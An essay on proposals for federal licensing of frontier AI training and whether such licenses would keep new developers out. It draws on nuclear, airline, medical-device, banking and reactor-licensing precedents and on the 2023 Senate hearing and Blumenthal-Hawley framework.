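# Federal licensing of frontier AI training as a barrier to new private developers

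## What a federal license to train AI would be

A federal license to train AI would be permission that a company must get from the United States government before training one of the most capable AI models. Training without one would be illegal, however careful the company was. No such license is in force as of December 2026. Since 2023, senators, researchers and AI companies have proposed versions of one, mostly to protect public safety. But a license can also determine who can compete. This matters most if the government owns or directs a leading AI effort, because it would then decide whether to admit its own rivals.

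The models at issue are called frontier models. The think tank Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), defines them as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A model therefore drops out of the category as better ones appear. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead among American companies, and Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft are also building frontier models.

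### How developers make a frontier model

A developer first buys or rents thousands of specialized chips housed in one large cluster. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) explains that an untrained model is filled with random numbers and can do nothing useful. These numbers are the model's weights. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text (a token) across an enormous body of writing, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly after each round of errors. Further training on narrower material, such as worked examples and human ratings, then teaches the model to follow instructions.

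Testing overlaps with all of this. A run can last several months, and companies commonly save a copy of the model partway through to test it, as Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) note in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Release comes last. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or publish them, which lets anyone download and alter the model. Staff often use a model internally well before release.

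Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For pretraining, it is roughly six times the number of weights in use times the number of tokens processed. A model with 300 billion weights that processes 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 2.7 × 10^25 operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would finish in about 78 days. Twenty thousand would finish in about 39 days, but the training compute would be the same.

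Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-2. He says regulators like compute as a measure because a developer can calculate it before a run begins, but often learns what the model can do only afterwards. Compute is only a proxy for capability, since better data or algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same amount.

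### How a license differs from milder rules

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes licensing as authorization to do something that the law otherwise prohibits. A practical test for whether a requirement is a license is whether the applicant must wait if the agency does nothing, since most of the alternatives would let it go ahead.

Registration requires a company to file information, and filing is normally enough. For example, people who agree to act for a foreign government must register with the Justice Department within ten days, but they do not need its approval for the work. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, treats a register of frontier models as part of the legal groundwork the government can use to develop rules. Some registration is licensing in effect, however, because the Environmental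 Protection Agency "registers" a pesticide only after weighing its costs and benefits.

Notification requires less than a license, because the company only has to tell the government about a planned training run before starting it. The requirement could become stricter over time. Belfield describes a possible progression from advance notice to a compulsory risk assessment, and then to approval of individual runs, much as regulators already approve rocket launches.

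Mandatory testing requires a developer to let someone examine its model or safety practices. Illinois's S.B. 315 requires third-party evaluation, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of state and international rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank. A testing rule becomes a license only if a failed or missing test stops the training run or the release. The vocabulary is confusing here too, because in the text of the federal FRONTIER Act from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the outside assessors who review the largest developers' safety frameworks are themselves licensed.

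Under liability, a carmaker can sell a car with bad brakes and pay the people it injures afterwards. Smith argues for licensing frontier AI because some harms could be too severe to leave to a remedy that comes after them. A power to block models falls between licensing and liability. Senate negotiators wanted to pair such a power with a duty of care for AI companies, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The power can be formidable, but officials have to use it, and a developer needs no permission to begin.

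### Training licenses, deployment licenses and charters

A training license applies to a training run. The campaign group ControlAI has proposed one that would require a developer to present a detailed plan for reducing the risks before starting a run above a set amount of compute. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) suggests modeling AI licensing on the sequence used for nuclear power, in which a company needs a construction permit before it builds a reactor and an operating license before it runs one.

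A deployment license applies to the finished product, as drug approval does. Most early AI proposals were of this kind, including the 2023 framework of Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. A charter applies to the company, as with a national bank, which needs one to operate whatever loans it later makes. Anderljung and colleagues mention this choice only in a footnote, which notes that a government could license either the activity or the entity. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) gives a reason to focus on the entity: some risks arise from the developer's overall conduct, such as how it handles secret algorithms or guards against sabotage by its own staff, and no test of a single model would find them.

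A development license and a deployment license are very different obstacles for a newcomer. A deployment license leaves the company free to train a model and use it in-house, perhaps to develop other products that it then sells. Anderljung and colleagues give this as one reason to license development as well, along with the danger that someone steals a model before its release. A deployment license can still deter investors, who would have to pay for the whole training run before learning whether the company may sell the result. Smith notes that the conditions for deployment could also cover how the developer trained the model.

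A charter would restrict new developers earliest, since its refusal can end the business before there is a model to assess. Its effect on start-ups depends largely on which companies need one. In 2023, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed licensing "dominant" platforms, with dominance measured by users and sales. A start-up with neither could have entered the market without a license. Guha and colleagues criticize this as a gap in safety, pointing out that OpenAI was relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT.

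A single model can also require several licenses. In Smith's illustration, Microsoft would need a license for its data centers, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to release it. An entrant that rents its chips would then depend on its supplier's license as well as its own.

### The law in December 2026

None of these permissions exists in federal law for frontier training. CSIS, whose survey runs through June 2026, found no federal framework for frontier AI, only state laws based mainly on published safety plans. The law firm Steptoe (2026), in a selective tracker dated June 16, listed one enacted federal AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images posted without consent. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access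 to models. Under the order, the scheme authorizes no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing them.

The Center for American Progress argues that the administration has since established licensing in practice, through export controls and pressure on companies. Its evidence concerns the release of finished models and does not show that developers need permission to train them.

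An agency could not easily create a training license by itself. Mark and Scher think it would require a new statute because of the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political weight. In *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the Institute for Law & AI also expects that a full system of licenses for AI hardware, training and dissemination would need substantial legislation. The 2026 bills that would provide it have not become law. One of them, which Wilkins (2026) described in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, would require government permission for advanced AI work.

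### Shall-issue and may-issue licenses

A license's power to exclude a capable newcomer depends heavily on whether the statute requires regulators to license every qualified applicant or lets them choose among applicants. Under the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Treasurer to issue* provision, the treasurer "shall issue" a business license to any person who applies on the statute's terms, and an 1897 case confirms that there is no discretion to refuse a conforming application. Lawyers call this a shall-issue license. Iowa's casino licenses are may-issue. The statute in *Eugene J. Kopecky v. Iowa Racing and Gaming Commission* lets gambling regulators select, from competing applicants, the one that "best serves the interests of the citizens of Iowa", so a casino company can meet every eligibility rule and still be refused.

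A shall-issue license can impose costs, perhaps heavy ones, but it cannot by itself protect a monopoly, because the government must grant it to every applicant who meets the requirements. Licensing can keep out a qualified rival only if someone in government has the power to refuse its application.

The distinction is less clear in practice. Guha and colleagues warn that requirements that are onerous enough would act as a partial ban, and a rule that only three companies can afford to satisfy is not very different from a list of three companies. Anderljung and colleagues see the same danger and suggest subsidies for smaller developers. A shall-issue statute without a deadline also allows the regulator to delay.

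Vague conditions are a bigger problem. A shall-issue license needs criteria that an applicant can check for itself, and Guha and colleagues doubt that anyone can write good ones for general-purpose models, whose uses nobody fully knows when they are built. Anderljung and colleagues would grant the license once a developer demonstrates compliance with specified safety standards, which is shall-issue in form. Belfield would allow a training run only if regulators are assured that its risks are low enough, which gives them discretion even if the statute says they "shall" issue the license.

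Courts can partly check the agency's power to refuse a license. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to spell out what entitlement a developer has to approval and when it begins. A company that the agency turns away has much more to enforce in court if the law clearly entitles it to approval than if approval is at the agency's discretion.

### A government program with outsiders

Suppose the government merges OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind into one program, or keeps them separate and directs their work. Belfield proposes something close to this, a partnership of the United States, its allies and companies that begins with a pilot project and eventually brings in the remaining companies. Participants would get access to advanced chips in return for joining. A program that lacked this incentive, and left chip suppliers free to sell to anyone, investors free to fund anyone and staff free to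 leave, would be more exposed to new private developers.

A merger of this kind removes the existing rivals but leaves in place most of what a new one would need. Engineers who resign take their knowledge with them. Investors whom the government has bought out have cash and a reason to look for the next company. Chipmakers and cloud providers that used to serve several competing labs now have one very large customer, and might well welcome a second. The new rival could be a start-up or an established company that had stayed out of frontier AI until the merger reduced the number of competitors.

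Cost alone might keep newcomers out. Belfield projected that a frontier training run in 2030 could require cumulative investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, more than he thought any start-up could raise. If he is right, a license would matter mainly for the richest companies. But if investors would fund newcomers on that scale, a license would be one of the few barriers the government still controls.

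### Four conditions for keeping an entrant out

For a license to stop such an entrant, all of the following must hold:

1. The trigger, meaning the legal test for who needs a license, covers the entrant's training run.
2. The agency refuses permission, delays it too long, or sets conditions that the entrant cannot afford.
3. The government detects unlicensed training in time and punishes it.
4. The entrant has no equivalent route outside the license.

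A licensing requirement triggered by an amount of compute can fail without anyone noticing, because a developer that reaches the same capability with less compute never has to apply.

A delay in granting a license may hinder a new developer as much as a refusal. Guha and colleagues cite median review times for new drugs of 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992, and of 10.1 months for standard applications in 2018. A drug is still worth selling after a ten-month wait, but a planned frontier model may no longer be at the frontier by the time its developer gets permission to train it.

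The words "in time" are an important part of the third condition because a fine cannot recall copies of a model that has already spread. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and Anderljung and colleagues report that users had posted them on several websites within a week. A large training run takes months, which gives the government a chance to act before the weights can spread, if it knows where to look.

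As for the fourth, an entrant might train in another country or start from weights that others have published. Guha and colleagues expect unlicensed development outside the United States to be especially hard to prevent, even if allies adopt similar rules.

All four requirements must hold, which is less likely than it may seem. If each had an 80 percent chance of holding, independently of the rest, all four would hold about 41 percent of the time. But they are not independent, because meeting one can make another harder to meet. A trigger wide enough to catch every serious entrant also catches many harmless developers, and processing their applications takes up staff who might otherwise look for unlicensed training runs. An agency that turns away every newcomer also gives the best-funded ones a strong reason to train abroad.

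## 1946–2022: What earlier federal licenses did to new entrants

Atomic energy is the closest American precedent for licensing a technology that the government also develops. Congress shut private companies out of the field in 1946 and let them in under license in 1954. Airlines, trucking, banking and medical devices are less like AI, but economists have measured the effects of licensing on new entrants more closely in those industries.

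### Atomic energy, from monopoly to license

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that took over the laboratories and factories of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. Congress gave the commission ownership of all fissionable material in the country, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, and of every plant that made it in quantity. A company could mine uranium ore but needed a license to sell it. Private companies did much of the work, but as contractors. General Electric, for example, ran the government's plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State.

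The commission could enforce this without monitoring every laboratory, because a private reactor would have needed either enriched uranium, which only government plants produced, or tons of natural uranium, which nobody could buy without a license. Information about producing or using the material was also secret by default, even if a private researcher had discovered it.

Mark and Scher, who treat the Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, trace atomic secrecy to physicists rather than officials. Leo Szilard and others began withholding papers in 1940. Probably the most important one showed that graphite would work well in a reactor to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, rejected it, and never obtained enough of the heavy water they turned to instead. But much of the basic science was already public, and a weapon also required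 an enormous industrial plant. The monopoly kept out American companies, but the Soviet Union, which had stolen American designs and built its own plants, tested a bomb in August 1949.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own and operate reactors under license. The Atomic Energy Commission kept ownership of the fuel and leased it out until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964. The act required the commission to grant commercial licenses on a nonexclusive basis to applicants who met the statute's conditions. But it also required the commission to refuse any license that, in the commission's opinion, would harm national security or public health and safety, which gave the commission wide discretion.

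The government did not need licenses for its own facilities, and neither did contractors who built or ran facilities on the commission's behalf, so the requirement fell on outsiders. The companies that did best under the new law had often already worked on the government's nuclear program. General Electric received the first power reactor license, in 1957, and its main rival was Westinghouse, which had developed the reactor for the Navy's first nuclear submarine. The commission both promoted and licensed nuclear power until 1974, when Congress voted to split it up, partly because those roles conflicted, and gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

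The history before 1954 is more instructive for a government AI program than what came later. The government then kept private developers out mainly by owning what they needed, and its power to refuse a license mattered less.

### Why companies ask for control over entry

The Atomic Energy Commission had its own program to protect, whereas in most licensed industries the demand for protection comes from private companies already in the business. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. Economists now call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in his article.

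Stigler argued that an industry with enough influence to get favors from the government has reason to prefer control over entry to cash. A subsidy attracts new companies, which then take a share of it, while control over entry keeps out the companies that would compete away the gain. He proposed as a general hypothesis that every industry with enough political power would seek to control entry.

His best example is the airlines. The Civil Aeronautics Board, created in 1938, had not allowed a single new trunk airline (a major long-distance carrier) to start by the time he wrote. An applicant needed a certificate that the public convenience and necessity required its service. This was an especially demanding may-issue license, since even a safe airline could be refused. An essay from the Hoover Institution uses the same board as its textbook case of regulatory capture. In 1978 Congress began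 to remove the board's control over entry, and within a few years new airlines such as People Express were flying, which shows that there had been companies that wanted to enter and could afford to.

The other cases are less clear. Stigler reports that the number of licensed interstate motor carriers in operation fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, even though applicants filed roughly 43,000 new applications and the trucking business grew immensely. Mergers could account for some of the decline. He also cites an estimate that federal deposit insurers used their power over new banks to cut entry by 60 percent.

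Stigler had stronger evidence on truck weight limits, which he could compare across 48 states in the early 1930s. States tended to set looser limits on four-wheel trucks where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where railroads specialized in long hauls that trucks could not yet take from them. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation. In Texas and Louisiana, the limits were clearly meant to protect railroads from competition. A truck that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, could carry 7,000 pounds, while a truck that served only one could carry 14,000. Legislators can therefore use a weight limit to restrict a competitor, even though it looks like a rule to protect roads and bridges.

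When Stigler tried to predict which states would license barbers, dentists and other occupations earliest, more than half of his coefficients were statistically insignificant, and he admitted that the results were not robust. His theory is therefore better at explaining who would want a barrier than at predicting who will get one. Stigler also thought some industries could not control entry even with the government's help. Nobody could police the supply of domestic servants, and a bus company with a protected route still had to compete with people sharing cars.

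Stigler's theory fits a government AI program awkwardly because it assumes a regulator with no business of its own, which private companies must win over with votes and money. An agency that licenses rivals to a government program would have a motive to refuse them even without lobbying, as the Atomic Energy Commission did. If the program were made up of merged private companies whose former owners or managers kept a stake in it, both the agency's own interest and private lobbying would favor refusing rivals.

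### The wait for medical devices

The airline record shows that a regulator can refuse every applicant, but not what a license costs a company that eventually gets one. The best measurements of that cost come from medical devices, which Congress put under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1976. The riskiest devices, such as pacemakers and replacement heart valves, need premarket approval, a review that requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness.

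Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, studied 847 of these approvals, in 249 narrow product categories, for applications submitted between 1977 and 2007. In the main test, Stern compared the first device approved in each category with the next one submitted after that approval, adjusting for medical specialty, year, expedited review and the company's past approvals. The first device spent 7.2 months longer under review, a 34 percent difference. Stern assumed that bringing a high-risk device to market cost $94 million on average and used a discount rate of 11.5 percent a year. On those assumptions, tying up capital for the extra months cost at least $6.7 million, about 7 percent of the average cost.

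The extra time seems to have come more from unclear application requirements than from the difficulty of understanding a new technology. Stern tested this on heart devices, where the FDA often opens a new category for a variation on something it already knows. The implantable defibrillator, which shocks the heart out of a dangerous rhythm, first won approval in the 1980s, and later designs went into categories of their own. Even when the FDA had already approved the underlying technology, approval took five to seven months longer for the first device in a new category. After the FDA published guidance on what an application should contain and how it would judge the results, approval times fell by about 40 percent, or 6.1 months. That estimate is less certain than the main one, because only 15 of the heart devices in the comparison came after the guidance.

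Drugs show the opposite pattern, so a licensing system does not necessarily penalize the first entrant. Across 693 drug approvals, review time rose about 2 percent with each successive drug for a given disease group. Application requirements are much the same from one drug to the next, so a pioneer has less to work out.

The device penalty also affected which companies were willing to go first. The share of companies short of money was 25 to 52 percent smaller among pioneers than among followers, depending on the definition. The journal version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), reports the same pattern for small companies and says it is consistent with those companies facing higher costs.

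But a pioneer in Stern's sense is the first applicant in a category, which may be a large and experienced company. An AI entrant that copied an established training method would be more like a follower, and might get its license faster than the incumbents had. An entrant with an unusual design would have more reason to worry about delay, since the regulator would have no published criteria for it.

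Because every device in Stern's data went through review, the comparison cannot show how many companies the requirement kept away. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) comes closer to measuring this by studying what happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for some established device types but not for similar ones. Among companies with no previous device submissions, moving a type from the strictest class to the middle one raised entry by 600 percent relative to the comparison groups, and moving a type from the middle class to the lightest raised it by 72 percent. In the lightest class, a company usually has to do little more than register its facility. Rogers cites survey estimates that the strictest route costs a company $75 million on average and the middle one $24 million.

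The 600 percent figure is striking, but a percentage that large can come from a small starting number. Incumbents also moved into the devices released from the strictest class, with a fivefold increase, so the old rules had done more than protect existing companies from start-ups. The devices were mature products whose dangers the FDA already understood, and Rogers says explicitly that the estimates concern improvements to existing technologies, not radically new ones. The estimates are still the best evidence here that a demanding license discourages newcomers who would otherwise enter.

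### Missing banks after 2008

A new American bank needs a charter, the kind of permission that one of the 2026 AI proposals would adapt, and it needs federal deposit insurance before it can take insured deposits. An average of more than 130 new banks opened each year between 1976 and 2009, but only four opened in total from 2010 to 2015. Congress had just passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a sweeping set of financial rules, and in 2009 deposit insurers had lengthened the period in which a new bank must stick to its approved business plan from three years to seven. The collapse in new banks looks at first like an even stronger case against licensing.

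Adams and Gramlich (2014), in *Where Are All the New Banks?*, tested this explanation with data on every American county from 1976 to 2013, almost 118,000 county-years. Their model predicts new banks from local population and income, interest rates and changes in regulation. A second version uses data from 1999 onward and adds unemployment and consumer credit. They then estimated how many banks would have opened in 2013 if the economy had been just as weak but nothing else had changed after the crisis. The second version predicts 136 new banks for 2006, close to the actual 145, and 34 for 2013. On that estimate, 75 percent of the decline would have happened without any new regulation.

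Adams and Gramlich also ran the model the other way, with the healthy economy of 2006 and whatever had changed from 2010 on, and it predicted about nine new banks, a fall of 94 percent. The falls of 75 and 94 percent add up to more than 100 because either problem is enough to put off the same founder, so it would be a mistake to blame regulation for the 25 percent that the economy doesn't explain. The effects multiply. If the economy left 25 percent of would-be founders and the other changes left 6 percent of those, only 1.5 percent would remain, or about two banks a year. The changes from 2010 on include new rules, interest rates near zero and a new fear of risk, which all arrived together. Adams and Gramlich conclude that regulation alone could have caused anywhere from none of the decline to 93 percent of it.

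Two other facts favor the economic explanation. New banks hold a lot of cash and have no older loans at higher rates, so low interest rates hurt them more than they hurt established banks. Existing banks also sharply reduced their expansion into new markets in the same years. Rules aimed only at new banks could not explain that reduction. However, a later Kansas City Fed study found that new banks had peaked at around 2.5 percent of all banks in each business cycle until the Great Recession, after which the pattern disappeared. An ordinary downturn would not explain that change, although years of low interest rates might.

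If the United States licensed AI training and new developers then stopped appearing, it would be similarly hard to identify the cause. Training costs, investor sentiment and the license could each explain this on its own, and counting new companies before and after licensing would not separate their effects.

### The bill for one reactor

NuScale, an Oregon company founded in 2007, designed a small reactor to be built mostly in a factory. It applied to the NRC for design certification on December 31, 2016. The NRC completed its safety evaluation on August 28, 2020, almost 44 months later, and certified the design in January 2023, more than six years after NuScale applied. Fortune (2023) reported that it was the seventh reactor design cleared for use in the United States and that the other six were for large conventional reactors.

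The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) charges applicants for its staff's time. According to the industry's trade group, NEI (2018), NuScale had run up $29 million in costs after 14 months and expected a final bill of $55 million to $65 million, on top of $12 million in fees for eight years of discussions before it applied. The forecast is plausible, although it came from a critic of the process. NRC figures show that six design certifications took between 108,000 and 257,104 staff hours each, which would cost $34 million to $82 million at the 2024 rate of $317 an hour.

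Preparing the application cost far more than the fees. Canary Media's *A small modular nuclear reactor just got US approval* reports that NuScale said it had spent over $500 million and two million hours of labor compiling the information it needed. It is unclear how much of this spending the license caused, since any responsible company would test a new reactor before selling it. The NRC's *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews* (2015) similarly said that most of an estimated $800 million for another project would have gone to developing and testing the design.

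NuScale did get its certificate, so a new company with rich backers could pass the review. The engineering company Fluor owned most of NuScale for much of this time. But the certificate did not allow anyone to build a reactor, and a utility would still need its own license for each site. By the time the certificate took effect, NuScale had already applied for approval of a more powerful version.

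### How well the comparison holds for AI

Frontier AI has some of the features that made atomic energy easy to control. There are few developers, they depend on few chip suppliers, and each model requires a very large investment. In *Certified Safe*, a proposal to adapt existing safety regulators to AI, Salvador (2024) argues that approval is workable partly because so few models would need it. He estimated that training the most capable models cost over $100 million in 2024 and expected the cost to reach $1 billion by 2027.

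Review fees of $65 million, the amount NuScale forecast, would add 6.5 percent to the cost of a billion-dollar training run, so they are unlikely to keep out a well-funded entrant. A delay would hurt much more. Salvador reports that the compute used to train models had grown more than fourfold a year since 2017. At a fourfold rate, the largest training runs would become 2.3 times as big during a delay of 7.2 months, the penalty Stern found for pioneer devices, and about 160 times as big during NuScale's 44 months.

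This calculation depends on other developers continuing to advance while the entrant waits. If every developer had to wait equally long for each new model, frontier models would improve more slowly and the entrant might not fall much further behind. If the government program were exempt, as the Atomic Energy Commission's contractors were, the delay would put the entrant at a lasting disadvantage.

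The analogy between nuclear and AI licensing is weakest on materials. Mark and Scher suggest that chips may be comparable to fissile material, and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. Chips are scarce and come from a handful of factories, which supports the comparison. But in 1946 the government already owned the plants that made fissile material and had no private reactor industry to displace, whereas private companies already own most AI chips and use them for much besides training frontier models. Enriched uranium also has to be made kilogram by kilogram, while anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them in hours. Much of the knowledge of how to train large models is already in published papers.

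The evidence on devices, banks and reactors also comes from agencies that were supposed to approve qualified applicants. It gives a reasonable idea of how much time and money an honest review might take, and of how much clear criteria can shorten the wait, but it offers very little insight into how an agency would treat a rival it wanted to keep out. The airlines and the atomic monopoly are better evidence of that, because exclusion lasted for years in both. However, they may be poor guides to AI training, because an airline cannot sell tickets in secret and nobody could enrich uranium in a rented building. Approval times would not reveal exclusion either, because they leave out refusals. A regulator could turn away every newcomer and still have a short average approval time if it licensed its favorites promptly.

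## 2023: Licensing reaches Congress

In 2023, AI licensing went from a Senate hearing to a written framework in less than four months. The Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the hearing on May 16, about half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and one of three witnesses, asked Congress to require licenses for the kind of model OpenAI was trying to build.

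### What Altman asked for

In his opening statement, Altman suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements for development and release" of models above a threshold of capabilities (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). His wording covered licenses for both training and deployment. Senator John Kennedy later asked each witness for two or three specific reforms, and Altman named three. A new agency would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. Before deployment, models would have to pass tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to copy themselves and escape their developer's control. Independent auditors would check the results.

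Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman on which models would need a license. Altman answered that the easiest test was the amount of compute, with a threshold that could go up or down as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a list of capabilities, although he thought it would be harder to write. His examples were manipulating people's beliefs or behavior and helping to create novel biological agents.

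Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he had in mind licenses for models approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He did not think the models of 2023 needed one. He wanted lighter rules for start-ups, researchers and open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use. He told Senator Peter Welch that the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and warned against a burden that smaller companies could not handle as his could.

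This exemption would protect newcomers only while they stayed behind the frontier. A start-up that raised enough money to rival OpenAI's best model would cross the same threshold and need the same license. Altman expected few companies to get that far, because of the resources required. When Senator Cory Booker asked whether such concentration was dangerous, Altman said it had benefits as well as dangers, since regulators would have fewer companies to watch closely. He added that consumers needed a choice. But a licensing agency that accepted his point about oversight would have a reason to keep the number of developers low.

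Senator Lindsey Graham supported licensing, comparing AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a license. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, wanted a review like the FDA's before a company released a model to 100 million people. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI, though she conceded that some tools might need a license.

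Hawley and Blumenthal, the two senators who would write the framework, also had doubts about a new agency. Hawley said the companies an agency is supposed to regulate usually end up controlling it, and he suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. Blumenthal warned that without money and scientific expertise, a new agency would be no match for the companies.

On May 22, OpenAI also called for an international authority that could inspect the most capable systems, require audits and restrict deployment, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Guha and colleagues report that Microsoft published a blueprint that called for licensing both large models and the data centers that host them.

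### The argument for licensing development

In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues argued for licensing in much more detail. Four of the paper's 24 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation, two listed Google DeepMind and one listed Microsoft. Most of the others worked at universities and research institutes. According to the paper, not every author endorsed every claim.

They argued for requiring a license before release because it is hard to know what a model can do. Users had repeatedly discovered abilities that developers missed, and had found ways around the safeguards on released models. Penalties imposed afterwards might therefore come too late.

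The case for licensing development as well as deployment rests mainly on how easily models spread. Training an advanced model cost tens of millions of dollars at the time, but running a finished one was far cheaper, so a thief could obtain capabilities he could never have afforded to create. A model can be stolen or leaked as soon as useful weights exist, perhaps months before the developer applies to release them. Companies also often give a new model to paid testers and their own staff before the public sees it, so there may be no clear moment when deployment begins.

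A development license might require a company to protect its models against theft, keep a register of safety incidents, and assess the risks before each new training run. The paper's precedents include experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate to fly, and laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, most of which must register and accept inspections. A development license would also let the regulator see what companies were building and update its rules sooner.

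Anderljung and colleagues thought that licensing was justified only for the riskiest AI work, where other approaches seemed inadequate, and that imposing it on the models of 2023 could be excessive. They feared that badly targeted rules would slow safety research. They also warned that regulation can strengthen incumbents even when the regulator has enough expertise, and they wanted lawmakers to actively counter this. Their suggestions included subsidies for smaller developers, independent experts, rotating roles within the agency, and a waiting period before regulators could take jobs in the industry. These measures could reduce an entrant's costs and the influence of its rivals, but they would not help an applicant that the government refused in order to protect its own program.

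*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a later paper with two of the same authors, recommended starting with broad principles, such as a requirement that frontier systems be "safe and secure", and adding specific rules as regulators learned more. This is a sensible safety policy, but it can be hard on newcomers. The paper assumed that frontier developers could handle the uncertainty, and accepted that more specific rules might be better if they couldn't. Google probably can, but a new company has to tell investors what the regulator will accept before it has ever been through a review. Stern's study of medical devices suggests that unclear requirements can delay a first applicant by months.

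### The framework, clause by clause

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework on September 8, 2023, as the law firm blog Inside Privacy (2023) reported. It outlined a law but did not include a bill. The full text, which the online AI policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), is only five paragraphs long.

The first paragraph calls for a licensing regime under an "independent oversight body". Companies would have to register with it if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. This went well beyond what Altman had requested, because GPT-4 was already on the market and a facial recognition company could be small and far from the frontier.

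The paragraph moves from registration to licensing without explaining what a company needs a license to do. Guha and colleagues interpret it as a license to deploy a model, and the requirement for testing before deployment supports that interpretation. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, took it to apply when companies develop such models, in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023). The first interpretation seems more likely, and it would let a start-up train any model and need a license only before release, whereas the second would require a license before the start-up began development.

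**The conditions.** To hold a license, a developer would have to maintain four programs:

- risk management, to identify and reduce dangers
- pre-deployment testing
- data governance, which usually means controls on how the company obtains and handles data
- adverse incident reporting, to tell the regulator when something goes wrong

The framework sets no minimum test score, whereas Altman had asked for tests that a model must pass. Read literally, the framework could allow a company to qualify by running a testing program, whatever the results. A regulator would probably not accept that for a dangerous model, so it would have to develop its own standard.

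The oversight body could audit companies "seeking licenses", so a start-up might face an audit before it had any revenue. Congress would also consider letting state attorneys general enforce the rules, in which case a new developer might have to satisfy officials in many states as well as the federal regulator. The body would also monitor AI's economic effects, including those on employment, but the framework does not make these a reason to refuse a license.

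**Conflicts of interest.** The body's staff would follow strong rules meant to limit industry capture and the "revolving door" between regulators and companies, which addresses part of Hawley's complaint at the hearing. But these rules are designed for officials who might later work for the companies they regulate. They would not remove the conflict if the same government both licensed private developers and ran a competing program. The licensing clause applies only to "companies", so a federal laboratory that trained its own model would apparently need no license. A program made up of merged companies might still need one, unless Congress exempted it.

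The other four paragraphs cover matters other than licensing, though some would affect new developers too. The oversight body and private plaintiffs could hold AI companies liable for harms, so a license would not protect its holder from lawsuits. Congress would clarify that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not cover AI. Export controls and sanctions would limit the transfer of advanced models and hardware to countries such as China and Russia. Depending on how Congress wrote them, these controls could restrict open-source developers even if no license were required, because anyone in those countries can download published weights.

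Developers would also have to disclose essential information about their training data and their models' accuracy and safety. They would have to give independent researchers access to the data needed to evaluate the models. Companies would have to label deepfakes, tell people when AI is making important decisions about them, and offer human review. Strict limits would apply to generative AI involving children.

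### What the framework left open

The framework contains no compute threshold, so the number of companies it would cover depends on what "sophisticated" means. If it means as capable as GPT-4, more companies would need a license every year as training became cheaper. If it means close to the current frontier, the number might stay small.

The framework also sets no standard for refusing a license and no deadline for a decision. An agency could therefore delay an application indefinitely without having to defend a refusal. The framework provides for liability when AI causes harm but specifies no penalty for operating without a license. It has no procedure for appeals and no exemption for small companies, although Altman had asked for one.

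Some of these gaps are normal in an outline. The Center for AI Policy, which supported the framework, wanted the eventual bill to set specific criteria for which models needed a license. It also wanted the oversight body to adjust its thresholds as algorithms improved, and to offer a fast-track exemption for models that clearly posed no catastrophic risk, such as those for fraud detection or self-driving vehicles. That exemption would depend on a model's purpose, so it would do little for a small company building a general-purpose rival to GPT-4.

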